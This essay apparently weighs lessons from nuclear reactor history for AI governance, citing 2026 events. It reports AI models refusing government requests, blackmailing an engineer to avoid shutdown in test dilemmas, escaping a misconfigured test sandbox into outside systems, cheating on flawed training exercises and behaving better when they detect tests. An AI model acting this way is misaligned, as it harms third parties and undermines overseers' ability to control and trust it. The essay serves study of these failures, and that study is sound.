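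Developers can train an AI model to refuse some requests, a power that reactor builders never had over the production of plutonium. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. The same power counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority treated a model that might refuse an order as a risk to the military.

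Anthropic could also stop supplying the department, and its chief executive repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. How much that matters depends on the alternative suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By 10 September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models. Vincent's earlier article, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), describes how two competitors joined the military's general AI service.

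The department had planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took until early October because the model was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. This made Claude harder to replace, but the whole change took a little over seven months from Trump's order, which is good evidence that the department was not locked in. Michael also said military users preferred some of the replacements, but he had led the negotiations against Anthropic and had a strong incentive to say so.

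Being early did give Anthropic some influence. Its two limits stayed in force while it supplied the department, including the period when Michael says the Pentagon had only one model to rely on. They would have lasted longer if its competitors had insisted on the same terms. Suppose four companies can each meet the military's needs, so a limit holds only if all four insist on it. If each has an even chance of insisting and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen. In practice the companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. The designation gave all of them more to lose by refusing, although employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

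## Whether AI's origins can predict its safety

People who want to shape AI early argue from technologies such as nuclear power that change is easier at the start, when only a few people have to agree. Researchers have not yet spent their careers on one approach, customers have not built businesses around it, and no industry has money to spend defending it. The norms, institutions and designs that exist when the technology spreads become the easiest ones to follow. Anyone who waits will have to persuade far more people, many of whom will have something to lose.

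There is some evidence that a few respected people can hold back a field. Climate scientists long treated research on deliberately cooling the Earth as taboo, and few of them did any. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years, so a norm that depends on a few people can also collapse quickly. AI research is already too far along for a few scientists to discourage the whole subject.

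### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty with shaping a technology early. When a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they can see the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow", because the economy has come to depend on the technology.

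A simple inequality separates the parts of the problem. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × q × (L + H) > E

Here p is the chance that the technology has a serious hidden harm, and q is the chance that an early measure would prevent it. L is the cost of correcting the technology later, H is the harm it does before then, and E is the cost of the early measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5, q is 0.4 and E is 10. If a later correction would cost 100 and the harm in the meantime would be 20, the left side is 0.2 × 120 = 24, so acting early is better. If the correction cost and the harm were each 10, the left side would be only 4, and waiting would be better. But if correction still cost 10 and the harm were 200, the left side would be 42, and acting early would be better again. A low correction cost therefore weakens the case for early action only if the harm done in the meantime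 is also small.

Advocates of early shaping usually stress L, whereas Collingridge argues that nobody knows p at the start and that q is likely to be low, because people cannot aim a measure at a harm they have not imagined. Reactor history supports him here. The AEC's advisers raised the danger of a melted core only after utilities had begun to order large plants, so officials who had tried to settle reactor safety in 1953 might well have worried about something else. But some precautions need less foresight. A strong containment building helps in many kinds of accident, including some its designers never thought of.

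Collingridge's remedies relied more on flexibility than on prediction. They include keeping several technical options open, making a technology less sensitive to mistakes, and choosing many small units over a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. They add that experience of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about a new technology. That is the best reason to consult reactor history, but it applies only where reactors and AI are alike.

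Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma at its worst. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, instead counts civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management. Reactors are few, technically competent organisations run most of them, and engineers can add several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to the next. Late correction was therefore expensive but possible. After Chernobyl, engineers made the remaining RBMKs safer without replacing them. The article predicts much more trouble with technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", a description that fits AI better than reactors.

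### How AI differs from a reactor

Both technologies have physical bottlenecks. A country without enriched uranium could not run a light water reactor, and a company without many thousands of advanced chips cannot train a leading AI model. Governments can count and restrict these chips. But a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas an inspector can recognise a reactor under construction. People can also run a finished model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, so this bottleneck restricts who can make the most capable models more than who can use them.

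Reactors stay in use much longer than AI models. Calder Hall ran for 47 years with the basic design its builders chose for plutonium. Anthropic trained at least eleven models between the Claude 4 series of May 2025 and September 2026. A bad decision about one model can therefore disappear within a year, which makes L much smaller than it was for a reactor. But developers carry some things from one model to the next, such as training exercises, test methods and staff habits, and an early mistake in one of these could outlast any single model.

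With nuclear power, governments can also separate civilian from military use by having inspectors watch enrichment plants or track used fuel. AI has no equivalent of used fuel, because the same model can serve a bank and an army. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, wrote in 2021 that governments would have to regulate nuclear weapons even if nuclear power stations were perfectly clean, and that in the same way, no number of beneficial AI projects removes the need to prevent harmful ones. If she is right, knowing that a model began as a civilian product is little help in deciding which precautions it needs.

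Copies of an AI model share its flaws, so many systems can fail in the same way. Suppose engineers build 100 plants separately, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one plant has the flaw, but almost certainly only a few do. If 100 companies instead use copies of one AI model with a 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed systems is one in both cases, but operators of the separate plants can learn from the first accident before the others fail. Reactors of one type also share flaws, as the RBMKs did, so the difference is one of degree. Copying also makes repairs easier when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can correct the model for every customer at once. It can't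 do that for downloaded copies.

The last difference may matter most. An AI agent, meaning a model that chooses and carries out its own series of steps, may look for another way to reach its goal when it meets an obstacle, whereas a reactor does not look for another way to reach full power when someone shuts a valve. The agent's safety therefore depends partly on how it tends to behave, which developers influence through training, long after anyone has decided who will pay for the technology.

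### Civilian models and the 2026 incidents

In 2026 models from commercial laboratories broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. In each one, Anthropic was testing a model's hacking skills on a practice target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left a connection open. The models then gained access to outside organisations' systems. They were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is usual in such tests.

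Anthropic and OpenAI were both affected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

At first Anthropic treated its own incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It changed its view after a closer investigation found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. For the most serious case, investigators re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. They found no sign that any of the models had hidden its actions or pursued a goal of its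 own. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

A civilian origin therefore did not ensure safe behaviour, even at a company founded with safety in mind. The incidents can't show whether a military origin would have been better or worse, because there is no comparable set of models that a government built and tested. They also occurred when the models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

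The differences between Anthropic's own models are more informative. In a later simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. All three came from the same company, with the same founders and much the same investors, so their origin cannot explain a gap that large. The cause must be something that changed within a few months. The size of the gap is less certain, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

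### How far good training carries over

Anthropic had already studied a milder version of the same problem. In 2025 its researchers found that leading models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of extra training would stop this. They mostly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because both were trained on text that predated the published tests and so could not recognise them.

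The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on cases like the test. They generated thousands of stories in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept the answers in which it resisted the temptation. They then improved the answers by having the model also explain its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a quite different kind of case, in which a person faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

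| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Bad behaviour on three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising people on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

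Although nobody in the advice asks an AI to resist temptation, training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of direct examples and used about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, because when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

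In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before its other training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training, the stage meant to teach a model how to behave, could end up with different values depending on which documents about their intended character they had read beforehand. This can fairly be called path dependence. But a developer can choose those documents again for every new model, whereas nobody could go back and change the first reactor orders. The idea that early shaping matters may therefore be sound for training a model but much weaker as an account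 of an industry's history.

Other researchers are less confident about what training can do. Jack Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team increasingly has to investigate real cases of misbehaviour.

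The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test generalised poorly, improving the model's score on those cases but not on separate checks. They tried many sets of training data and reported which ones generalised best. Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out in practice, including with newer models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods might become less effective as models grow more capable, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not cover. The company that developed Mythos 5 was already using these methods.

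Correcting a known fault is becoming easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But someone had already identified each fault and written a test for it.

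AI may partly reverse Collingridge's dilemma. He expected people to learn more about a technology over time while it became harder to control. AI has stayed fairly easy to correct, but knowledge about it may become harder to get, and even a developer that can fix almost any fault within weeks has to find it first. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what the models write down. Anthropic's investigators add that models may detect tests and behave better during them.

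### Training methods or commercial pressure?

Anthropic's investigators did not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did, but their evidence points to both training methods and commercial pressure.

Much of a modern model's training consists of exercises marked by a computer. If an exercise has a loophole or no honest solution, the model may earn a good mark by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls such defects "disproportionately large contributors" to misbehaviour. To test this, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own flawed exercises. The model learned to pursue high scores by harmful means. In one simulation, a model trained to cheat attacked an outside company's website in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did so.

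That problem comes from the method, but haste made it worse. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing exercises faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. Anthropic does not say why it had been working so fast, but competition with other laboratories is the likely reason. A government racing a rival would feel much the same pressure.

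Commercial considerations most clearly influenced Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting round whatever blocks it. Staff worried that these exercises made the model lazy. They found the version without them much more usable and expected customers to agree, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. A version it later trained with a broader set of them had an average score for biased reasoning of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

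The profit motive was probably not the only cause. Staff had weak evidence that the exercises did harm and little evidence that they helped, and their safety tests showed only a small difference between the two versions. Any customer, including an army, might have preferred the model that seemed less lazy. The company also changed its policy after the incidents without changing its owners or its need for revenue. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and a company has reason to blame a problem it can fix without slowing down much.

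### Proposals for a Manhattan Project

Some people think governments should take over the development of the most powerful AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or surpass people at all mental work. Its main reason was competition with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect such systems from foreign spies and should not control them.

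The American government has since compared a narrower project to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which the order described as comparable in urgency and ambition. The mission combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI for scientific research, and it works with private companies instead of replacing them.

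In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that other countries would not wait quietly while the United States built a system that might dominate them. Rivals could steal the work or sabotage the data centres, which are too large to hide. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the case for racing undermines itself, because if advanced AI would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war more likely, gives developers less time to keep the system under control, and leaves the winner with power that could threaten democracy at home.

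These objections apply more strongly to a secret national race than to a government that wants to slow or supervise development. Anthropic wants governments and companies to agree on mutually verifiable limits on the pace of development. A company near the front of the field could benefit from such limits, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Reactor history most clearly supports a warning about secrecy, which kept bad news from people who needed it at both the AEC and Chernobyl. Anthropic published reports on its incidents within months, which let other laboratories look for the same faults. But some secrecy has a purpose, because a stolen AI model would be much easier to copy than a reactor. Reactor history can't show whether a government would guard AI models better than companies do.

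The rush to build Shippingport is the closest parallel to a hurried AI programme. A crash programme for AI would probably also start from whatever was furthest ahead, which today means existing training methods with their known faults. Developers would have less time to correct those faults. The Manhattan Project is a poor model, partly because its scientists could learn from one test explosion whether their device worked. No single test can show that an AI model will behave well in situations its developers have not imagined.

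The evidence on choice of design is mixed. A government can pay for an option that no buyer would try, as the AEC did with the molten salt reactor and China is doing now. A state programme could likewise pay for safer training methods that make a model less pleasant to use. But the AEC later concentrated on the fast breeder and diverted money from safety research to fund it. When several AI companies compete, one such bad decision affects only part of the field.

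A state project would give the government firmer control over AI. Anthropic could refuse some of the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, but a government laboratory could not. A state project would also need someone outside it with the power to stop its work. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress voted in 1974 to break it up, partly because critics thought no single body could do both jobs honestly.
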